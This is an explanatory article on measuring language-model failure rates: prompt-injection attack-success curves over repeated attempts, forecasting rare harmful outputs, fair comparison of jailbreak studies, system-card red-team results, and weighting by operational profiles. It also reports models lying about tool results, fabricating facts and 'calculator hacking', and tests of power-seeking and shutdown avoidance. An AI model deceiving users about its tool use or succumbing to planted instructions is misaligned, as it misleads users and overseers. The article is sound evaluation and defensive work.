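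Real curves are much flatter than they would be if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's results for that model. In *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for somebody else. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Equal, independent chances would have given 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, in a test where the model operated a computer's graphical interface without extra safeguards. With equal, independent chances, the success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt.

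Some requests may be much harder than others, as in the table's second set. Another possible reason is that the attempts aren't independent. If someone's first attempt fails and their second closely resembles it, the second will probably fail for the same reason. A person who learns from each reply could instead raise the curve above the formula's prediction. Readers can't tell these explanations apart from the shape of the curve alone, so testers need to publish the number of successes for each request.

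### Where power laws come from

Two research teams, one studying mathematics problems and the other harmful requests, had found that success over repeated attempts often follows a *power law*:

$$-\log S(k) \approx a\,k^{-\gamma},$$

where $a$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. Once most requests have succeeded, the left side is close to $1-S(k)$, the share that have not succeeded yet. Under a power law with $\gamma = 1$, ten times as many attempts cut this share to a tenth.

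Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that this is puzzling, because the chance that a single request has had no success after $k$ attempts is $(1-p_i)^k$, which falls exponentially. With $p_i = 0.5$, it is about one in 1,000 after ten attempts and one in a million after 20. They confirmed the exponential fall for each of 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, even though most of the averages followed power laws.

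The explanation is that the requests have very different success probabilities. Suppose these are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share with no success after $k$ attempts is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

which is 9% after ten attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. The easy requests succeed at once, and those that remain are increasingly the ones with tiny probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. If the density of requests near $p=0$ is proportional to $p^{\gamma-1}$, the average follows a power law with exponent $\gamma$. Under mild conditions the reverse also holds, so a power law implies this pattern near zero.

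Llama 3 8B was an exception because its success rate rose faster than a power law. Every harmful request succeeded against it within the attempts allowed, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

This makes extrapolation risky because the far end of the curve depends on whether some requests have a very low chance of success or none, which a short test can't distinguish. In the set where half the requests have a 2% chance, suppose the other half have a chance of one in 10,000 instead of zero. The success rate at 100 attempts barely changes, from 43.4% to 43.9%, but at 10,000 attempts it is 82% instead of 50%. A tester making 100 attempts per request would need a very large number of requests to notice the difference.

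Schaeffer and colleagues suggest estimating the distribution of success probabilities across requests, then calculating the curve from it. Their method also uses the number of requests that never succeeded, which shows how many probabilities are too small to measure. On synthetic data with a known exponent, its relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a line to the curve. But the method has to assume a shape for the distribution. The smooth shapes they use give no group of requests a chance of exactly zero, so the predicted success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. That prediction is wrong if some requests can never succeed, and no finite number of failed attempts can prove that a request can't.

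### Forecasting failures that a test didn't find

A developer may also want to extrapolate from a test of, say, 1,000 queries to the billions that the released model might receive. Kaur's calculation showed how little a test with no failures can rule out when each response counts only as a pass or a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each query by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to that query shows the behaviour. A query that the model refuses in every test run may still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour.

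They forecast the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, and convert the score there back to a probability.

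In symbols, if $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ reaches, the line and the forecast are

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + c, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}},$$

with a negative slope $a$. The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which the line is straight.

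For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Between these two points, $-\log p$ falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Along the line, it falls by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast elicitation probability is therefore about 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 2% for the worst of 100,000.

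The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote the queries, and they forecast results for tens of thousands of them from samples of 100 to 1,000. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. The baseline in the table assumes all the scores follow a normal distribution. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

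| What they forecast | Average error, Gumbel method | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The method clearly beats the baseline, but an error of 1.7 means being wrong by a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the average errors were under two percentage points. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a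 model look safe.

A smaller experiment addressed the real question more directly by sampling whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and three quarters of the time they correctly predicted when it would exceed 50%. They are useful for deciding where to test further, but too uncertain to justify a release by themselves.

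The researchers also forecast how different system prompts would affect a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The average error was 5 points over all questions. It rose to 14 points on the questions where a developer most needs a forecast, which are those where no system prompt in the test sample had made the undesired answer more likely than not.

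The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each query is unlikely to cause one. If 100,000 independent queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, the same as for 100 queries at 1% each.

All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. The people in the simulations don't adapt to the model's replies, and the larger samples were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues contrast their method with deliberately searching for failures. A search can find a failure too rare to matter in practice, or miss a common one by looking in the wrong place. For the bank, a forecast from ordinary calls would help estimate how often customers will see a leak, but it would be of little use for predicting whether a caller determined to cause one would succeed.

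### When two rates can be compared

Tables often rank models or attack methods by their attack success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many of these rankings are unfounded. Each rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, so comparing two rates makes sense only if the probabilities are comparable and the estimates are valid.

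Four choices define the probability of a successful attack: which goals count, what counts as success, the conditions of the attack, and how the results of several attempts are combined. When studies of attacks on language models compare results that combine attempts differently, they make the same kind of mistake as a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

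One example is a 2023 study that reported a success rate of 89% for its new method and 31% for an older one, both against Llama 2 13B. The older method got one response per request. The new method got 392, and a program picked the most promising one for the judge. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%. The extra responses could therefore produce a large gap even if the new method were no better on any single attempt. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of attempts.

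To test how much repetition achieves on its own, Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unaltered requests to the older Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with highly random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study with the same requests had reported 88% for the best of its 17 methods and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of these methods' apparent success came from repeated attempts.

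The researchers also show that two sampling settings can have the same one-attempt rate but very different curves. With Llama 2, the average rate on one attempt stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose with temperature. More random sampling reduced the chance of success for many requests, but for others it raised the chance from almost zero to a small positive number. Repeated attempts turn small chances into large ones, so over 49 attempts the increases outweighed the reductions.

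Testers who try several methods must also say when they chose the best one. Let $s_{ij}$ be the probability that method $j$ succeeds on request $i$. Choosing one method for all requests gives the left side of

$$\max_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_{ij} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j s_{ij},$$

and choosing the best method for each request gives the right side. If one method always works on half the requests and another always works on the other half, the left side is 50% and the right side is 100%. Researchers have used the name "Top-1" for both kinds of result. If they choose the winning method on the same requests that they use to report its success rate, the rate will also be too high, which is another case of circular analysis.

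Even with the same number of attempts, the requests may not test what the researchers intend. The 160 requests were supposed to break companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of those policies forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly allowed in two. The earlier study had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many of those successes may have been acceptable answers. A category may also have a higher success rate only because its requests were easier.

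Finally, the judge has to be valid for both systems. Even if its overall accuracy is the same on each, it can still overstate one system's rate and understate the other's. Using the same procedure doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, and it isn't always necessary. The bank might need different judges for English and Polish, which is fine as long as both accurately apply the same definition of a leak.

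### What recent system cards report

A *system card* is a document in which a developer describes a model and the tests it ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports prompt injection results by number of attempts. Gray Swan ran the test with 1,804 stored attacks, which it selected because they worked on several models.

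| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack-success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. These gaps are large, but the test conditions were slightly different. Gray Swan ran the Claude models with general blocking software but without defences specific to prompt injection, while the other models may have had extra safeguards.

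The average also hides differences between settings. Fable 5.1's rate at 15 attempts was 4.1% when it operated a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it used other tools. The low rates come from few successes. A breakdown of 7,124 runs of Fable 5.1 contains only five, a number that could plausibly double by chance. For Fable 5, the same breakdown gives success rates of 1.13% and 1.43% for two groups of runs, both higher than the 0.6% in the table. An overall rate can't be lower than the rates of all its parts, so Anthropic or Gray Swan must have calculated the two sets of figures differently.

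Results from different editions of a test aren't directly comparable either. In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted rates for Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. By September, the same model's rates were 0.4% and 4.8%. Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, and the blocking software could now pass some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0% with Opus 5's July rate of 2.0% would suggest that the rate had halved, but the September test shows a fall of almost four fifths.

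Anthropic acknowledges that stored attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. For coding, it therefore reports a second test, in which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. The table shows the system card's results for this attacker and for a stronger version with longer and more varied training, as the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models reasoned before answering and had no safeguards specific to prompt injection.

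| Model | Earlier attacker: attempts | Earlier attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 |

Opus 5's attack-success rate against the earlier attacker was 2.7% when counted by attempt and 68% when counted by scenario. Neither figure would have led a reader to expect the 90.9% measured when only the attacker changed. Opus 5 also did better than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but worse against the stronger one.

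Fable 5.1's figures describe a combination of models. The blocking software passed 64% of the requests in the stronger test to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were against that older model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. We can't conclude that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks passed to Opus 4.8, because the software may have left Fable 5.1 with the ones that were easier to resist. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version in November, and that version needs its own measurements.

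### Untried methods, detection and severity

The jump from 2.7% to 90.9% also shows why a low curve can't establish a model's worst case. The curve covers only the methods that people tried, and a better method may already exist or appear later. The same applies when no attack succeeds. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample, attacks of the same kind could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios, by the bound for tests with no failures. The result gives no bound for a new kind of attack.

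The high figures also need careful interpretation. Gray Swan's attacker trained on the scenarios in the test and had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic says that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they target, and that repeated attempts make attackers easier to detect. The 90.9% figure is therefore evidence that the model can fail in these scenarios, but it isn't an estimate of how often the model will fail for customers.

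The number of attempts a system allows can matter as much as the success rate per attempt. When Anthropic added software that looks for planted instructions before the model acts on them, the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 fell from 90.9% to 18.2% of attempts. The attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios, so the safeguard made no difference by that measure. But if the system had stopped each attacker after three attempts, the average chance of success would have been at most about 45%, assuming that attempts are independent and the chance of success stays the same. The bank should therefore look at the curve up to the number of attempts its software would allow a caller, and test whether a caller can get round the limit by starting again.

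A curve also counts every success equally. In Anthropic's browser test, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards, and staff confirmed by hand that all 29 were in low-severity scenarios. Another model with half as many successes could be more dangerous if one of them emptied a bank account. The bank could draw separate curves for its own assistant, one for leaked balances and one for unauthorised payments, and tolerate a much lower success rate for unauthorised payments.

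## How can results be weighted by what a model will meet in use?

A limit on attempts helps against a determined attacker, but most of the bank's callers only want to use their accounts. To predict how many of their conversations will end in a leak, the bank needs to know how often each condition occurs as well as how often the assistant fails under it. An *operational profile* is a list of the kinds of input a system will receive in use, with the probability of each.

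### Testing in proportion to use

The idea comes from software reliability engineering, which estimates how often a program will fail in service. *The Operational Profile* (Musa, 1996) traces it to a 1987 book that aimed to make tests reflect real use, so that measured reliability would too. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) recommends dividing development effort among a product's functions by how much people use them. If a deadline then cuts testing short, the most-used functions will have had the most tests.

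StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, also by Musa, gives an example based on an AT&T product that forwarded phone calls. The testers allocated 85 of their 500 test cases (17%) to processing fax calls, in line with the profile.

Testing weighted by expected use has a different purpose from looking for bugs. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the difference with an old study of nine IBM products. About a third of the faults in that study would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

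### The bank's failure rate in use

Suppose every conversation belongs to exactly one type. Let $p_k$ be the share of conversations of type $k$ and $r_k$ the assistant's failure rate in them. The probability that the next conversation is of type $k$ and ends in a failure is $p_k r_k$. No conversation belongs to two types, so these probabilities add up to the overall failure rate:

$$\lambda = \sum_k p_k\, r_k .$$

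This is the same average as before, but the probabilities now describe real use instead of a tester's sampling plan. The table applies it to the bank, using invented shares.

| Type of conversation | Share of use | Failure rate | Leaks per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged request | 50% | 1% | 500 |
| Reworded | 30% | 1% | 300 |
| Typing errors | 12% | 2% | 240 |
| Long irrelevant text | 5% | 4% | 200 |
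| Another language | 2.5% | 6% | 150 |
| Claimed authority | 0.5% | 20% | 100 |
| All | 100% | 1.49% | 1,490 |

The overall rate is 1.49%. The unweighted mean of the six rates is 5.67%, which would be right only if one caller in six claimed to be from head office. Claims of authority have the highest failure rate, at 20%, but they are so rare that they cause the fewest leaks. Halving the failure rate for typing errors would prevent 120 leaks, while cutting the rate for claims of authority from 20% to 1% would prevent 95.

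Moving a share $\delta$ of conversations from type $j$ to type $k$ changes the overall rate by $\delta(r_k - r_j)$. If claimed authority rises to 5% of conversations and unchanged requests fall to 45.5%, the overall rate rises by 0.855 percentage points to 2.345%, even though the assistant has not changed.

For this reason, Zhao argues that testers should assess reliability for specified users and conditions of use. A customer who always writes in Polish faces a failure rate of 6%, even though the bank's rate is 1.49%.

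A real conversation can fit more than one type, such as when a customer writes in Polish and makes typing errors. If such combinations are common, the bank should treat them as a separate type and measure the model's behaviour on it.

Testers can run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and then correct for this with the weights, as Zhao explains. Among 2,000 conversations in the profile's proportions, only about ten would contain a claim of authority, far too few to measure a rate of 20%. If the bank instead runs 333 conversations of each type, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) for the claimed-authority rate falls from 12.6 percentage points to 2.2. For the overall rate, it rises only from 0.27 points to 0.34.

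### How well does the bank know the shares?

Suppose the bank finds five claims of authority in 1,000 logged conversations. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use a formula that adds $s$ imaginary conversations of unknown type to the $M$ real ones. If $m$ of the real conversations are of the type in question, its expected share $p$ is lowest when none of the imaginary ones are of that type, and highest when all of them are:

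$$\frac{m}{M+s} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{m+s}{M+s}.$$

The *prior weight* $s$ sets how much the assumptions made before seeing the log can affect the result. With $s=2$, the share lies between 0.50% and 0.70%.

This range covers only the choice of prior assumptions. It is not a full margin of error, because it leaves out the possibility that these 1,000 conversations happened to contain unusually few claims of authority. An ordinary 95% confidence interval, which accounts for this possibility, runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%. Even at 1.16%, the bank's overall failure rate would be only 1.62%, so the bank can accept the uncertainty in this case.

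Errors in sorting the log may matter more, just as a judge's false alarms do when failures are rare. If 0.5% of conversations contain claims of authority and a program wrongly labels 1% of the rest as containing them, the measured share will be about 1.5%, so people should check a sample of these labels too.

### From image classifiers to language models

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, applied the weighted sum to *classifiers*, models that sort inputs such as images into classes. Their method has four steps:

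1. Divide all possible inputs into cells so small that everything in a cell should have the same label.
2. Estimate from a dataset what share of real inputs falls in each cell.
3. Try random inputs from each cell and measure how often the classifier gives the wrong label.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its share of use and add up the results.

In one example, the inputs were points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The average failure rate over the cells was 0.30%, but weighting the cells by expected use raised it to 0.49%, because the mistakes were concentrated in a heavily used region near the boundary between two classes. For images of handwritten digits, weighting lowered the rate from 10.7% to 3.7%.

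The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features, so for images the researchers compressed each input to 8 or 16 numbers and tested only the most-used cells. They suggest that a cautious tester could assume a failure rate of 100% in the rest. If the tested cells cover 99% of use, the untested ones then add one percentage point to the estimated failure rate, so the method can't support a claim that the rate is below 1%. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of this work, shows how such estimates can support a safety case for a whole vehicle, with underwater and ground vehicles as examples.

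Cells of this kind need a measure of distance between inputs, and there is no agreed measure for prompts. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, use kinds of task instead of cells. Their method, HIP-LLM, groups kinds of task into domains such as coding and reasoning, and weights the results first within each domain and then across domains. Results for one kind of task also inform the estimates for related kinds with few tests. To avoid depending on a single set of prior assumptions, HIP-LLM repeats the calculation with many and reports the range of answers.

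In the main example, GPT-4o correctly answered 91% of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but only 55% of questions from school reading tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. If school-test questions make up 10% of use, the weighted scores are close, at 87% for GPT-4o and 89% for Sonnet. If they make up 90%, GPT-4o falls to 59% and Sonnet only to 85%.

The arithmetic is sound, but the 55% figure is doubtful. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82% on the same questions. The paper's figures for GPT-4o's overall reliability also conflict, since the text gives 80% or more but the table of scores implies about 68%. A simulation with a known reliability doesn't settle how well the method works, because some of its central estimates lie outside their own 90% intervals.

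HIP-LLM also estimates the probability of completing $n$ future tasks without a failure, which is $(1-\lambda)^n$ if the failure probability $\lambda$ is known and the tasks are independent draws from the profile. For the bank, this gives an 86% chance of ten conversations without a leak. But one customer's conversations aren't independent draws from the profile, and a customer who always writes in Polish has only a 54% chance of ten leak-free conversations.

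Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to tasks that start without memory of earlier ones. They had no usage data and took their weights from the sizes of the benchmarks, which they present as a demonstration, not as a way to obtain a real usage profile. They leave the tester to decide what counts as a failure, a problem that may arise well before the choice of weights.

### Nine substances and a vote

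Tunctürk and colleagues extended HIP-LLM to systems in which several models work together. Their case study is a program that looks up a chemical and returns its official hazard statements. Three models read the same saved web page, and the program keeps each statement that a majority of them report. The researchers ran the program ten times on each of nine substances and assumed that 20% of real requests would be for substances with one hazard statement and 80% for substances with several.

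| System | Wrong answers | Estimated failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

Voting protected well against the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one, because two weak models that make the same mistake can outvote a strong one. If the voting step itself fails with probability $v$, and at least two models fail with probability $q$, the system's failure rate is $v + (1-v)q$, which can't be lower than $v$ however good the models are. At $v = 5\%$, the researchers estimate that the whole system fails 8.3% to 10.8% of the time, hardly better than Gemini alone.

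These figures come from only nine hand-picked substances. All seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance, so the ten runs per substance are far from independent. When the researchers counted each substance once, GPT-5-mini's range widened to between 0.4% and 34%, and they could no longer distinguish the vote's results from the best model's.

They also tried a range of profiles, with single-statement substances making up anywhere from 5% to 35% of requests. This widened their predicted range for the vote from 2.6 points to 3.8. More testing would therefore have narrowed the range more than better usage data would. A log of real requests would also have been hard to use, because nobody can sort a request by its number of hazard statements without already knowing the answer. The bank's types are easier to sort by, since a reader can recognise a claim of authority without knowing how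 the assistant replied.

### Rare failures that do the most harm

A count of leaks, like an attack-success curve, does not account for differences in harm. An unverified caller is usually the account holder, who is harmed little by hearing the balance too early, but a caller who falsely claims to be from head office is probably a fraudster. The most harmful type of leak is also the rarest, so weighting by frequency gives it the least weight.

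One remedy is to multiply each term by a severity $s_k$:

$$H = \sum_k p_k\, r_k\, s_k .$$

If a leak to a false official counts 50 times as much as any other, claims of authority account for 78% of the harm. If it counts three times as much, they account for only 18%. The result depends heavily on the chosen weight. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) chose weights of 3, 2 and 1 for a test of bias, so that bias in medicine or hiring counts three times as much as bias in news summaries. They acknowledge that the categories involve judgement and that other uses may need different ones. For example, they give translation in general a weight of 2, but medical translation belongs in the top category.

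Severity can also vary between responses to the same kind of request. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades unsafe responses on four levels that combine how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) gives separate scores for severity and for the likelihood of harm to the particular user, so advice to take on a large debt scores worse for someone with no income. Separate scores are more useful to the bank, because it can see whether a type of leak is dangerous or merely common. *SHARP* (2026) summarises social harm with statistics that are sensitive to worst-case failures, instead of relying on the average.

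Even with severity weights, a system can offset serious failures with improvements elsewhere. With a weight of three, the assistant could leak to 40% of false officials instead of 20% and get the same total if it stopped leaking after rewordings. The bank can prevent this with a separate limit, such as leaks in at most 1% of conversations with a claim of authority. That limit doesn't depend on how common such conversations are, and the assistant far exceeds it despite its overall rate of 1.49%. Musa's advice on releases, as StickyMinds reports it, likewise combines a target for the overall failure rate with a requirement to fix the causes of all known high-severity failures.

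Even a tiny rate may be too high for the worst failures, because a failure that happens once in a million conversations will happen about 100 times in 100 million. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this multiplication to turn test results into expected incidents, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that harmful outputs which are rare for a "safe" model would still occur at that scale. Plain sampling measures such rates inefficiently. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead keep shifting their samples towards unfinished responses that look likely to end in the failure. They identify these responses from the model's internal activity, so a bank that rents its model from a developer probably couldn't use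 the method itself.

### People who adapt to the model

The weighted sum assumes the shares are fixed, but fraudsters look for whatever works. Once they learn that one in five claims of authority succeeds, they will make more of them, and the share of such claims will rise because the model fails on them so often. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* states that its multiplication assumes fixed conditions and doesn't model adaptive or adversarial behaviour.

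This objection is decisive for attacks but not for ordinary callers. Zhao likewise separates reliability from security, which needs its own threat analysis. The bank could therefore report 1.49% as an estimate for its present mix of callers, and use the curve for repeated attacks to judge its defences.

It can also calculate how far the mix would have to change before the estimate became unacceptable. If new claims of authority replace unchanged requests, they would have to reach about 14% of all conversations before the overall rate passed 4%. This gives some reassurance about the overall rate, but not about the harm to individual victims. The calculation also assumes that the success rate stays at 20%, and practised fraudsters may do better.

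Ordinary callers also adapt. If the assistant handles long messages badly, people may learn to write short ones, and long messages will then be rare in the log. If a bank improves the assistant on long messages, their share may rise, so the bank should estimate the profile again after every major change.

### New uses without logs

A bank that has never had an assistant has no conversations to count. Musa considered this problem manageable, since companies usually have more information about use than their engineers realise. According to StickyMinds, they can look at an earlier release, a similar product, or the business case, which normally has to estimate how much people will use each function. Musa adds that a usage profile with errors is far better than none. That is reasonable for deciding what to test first, but a failure rate based on a single guessed profile could be very misleading.

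The bank can instead set a plausible range for each share. Unchanged and reworded requests both fail 1% of the time, so the overall rate is 1% plus whatever the other four types add.

| Type of conversation | Plausible share | Added to the 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 5% to 20% | 0.05 to 0.20 points |
| Long irrelevant text | 2% to 10% | 0.06 to 0.30 points |
| Another language | 1% to 20% | 0.05 to 1.00 points |
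| Claimed authority | 0.1% to 5% | 0.02 to 0.95 points |

The overall rate then lies between about 1.2% and 3.45%, so it stays below 4% for every profile in the range, provided that the six failure rates are right. Most of the width comes from the last two rows. The bank could easily narrow the range for language by checking which languages its customers use on the phone, but it has no similar way to predict how many people will pretend to be from head office.

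There may also be types of conversation that nobody has thought of. Suppose the bank reserves 1% of use for them and assumes that the assistant always leaks in them, the worst-case value that Zhao and colleagues suggest for untested cells. The top of the range rises to about 4.4%, so the bank can no longer claim to be below its limit. It could open the assistant to a small group of customers first, and replace its guesses with the shares and failure rates measured in their conversations.

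## Do rates measured before release match those seen afterwards?

Before releasing a new model to customers, a bank that already runs an assistant can take real conversations from its log, have the new model write the next reply, and count the leaks. OpenAI has used this method with ChatGPT and compared the results with the rates it measured after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report that the method usually predicted the direction of large changes in a behaviour's rate. But its forecasts of the rates themselves were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

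### From old conversations to a forecast

The method, called *Deployment Simulation*, has five steps:

1. Draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and add them to the list.
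4. Fix the judge's instructions for each behaviour on the list, then record its rate in the new replies as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If $X$ is the new model and $Y$ the old one, let $r_c(X \to Y)$ be the rate of behaviour $c$ when $X$ replies to openings from conversations with $Y$. The forecast is

$$r_c(X) \approx r_c(X \to Y),$$

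where $r_c(X)$ is the rate after release. Drawing the openings at random gives each kind of conversation its share of past use, so nobody has to write out an operational profile.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They forecast the rates of 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 with long reasoning judged the replies both before and after release, so a match between the two rates doesn't show that either is correct.

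For the earlier releases, the researchers made their forecasts in retrospect. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, but then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the outcomes. They therefore made the main forecasts without knowing the outcomes, although the model was already in use.

### Predicting rises and falls

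The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, so the three changes of model gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

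Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. Every model scored zero on those prompts, so they could not indicate the direction of change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

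A simulation can also predict the direction of a change correctly but be far off on its size. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, the simulated rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, while the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6.

### How close were the rates?

The table gives the forecasts for seven of the 20 behaviours, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
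|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. This behaviour was forecast to almost disappear but became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

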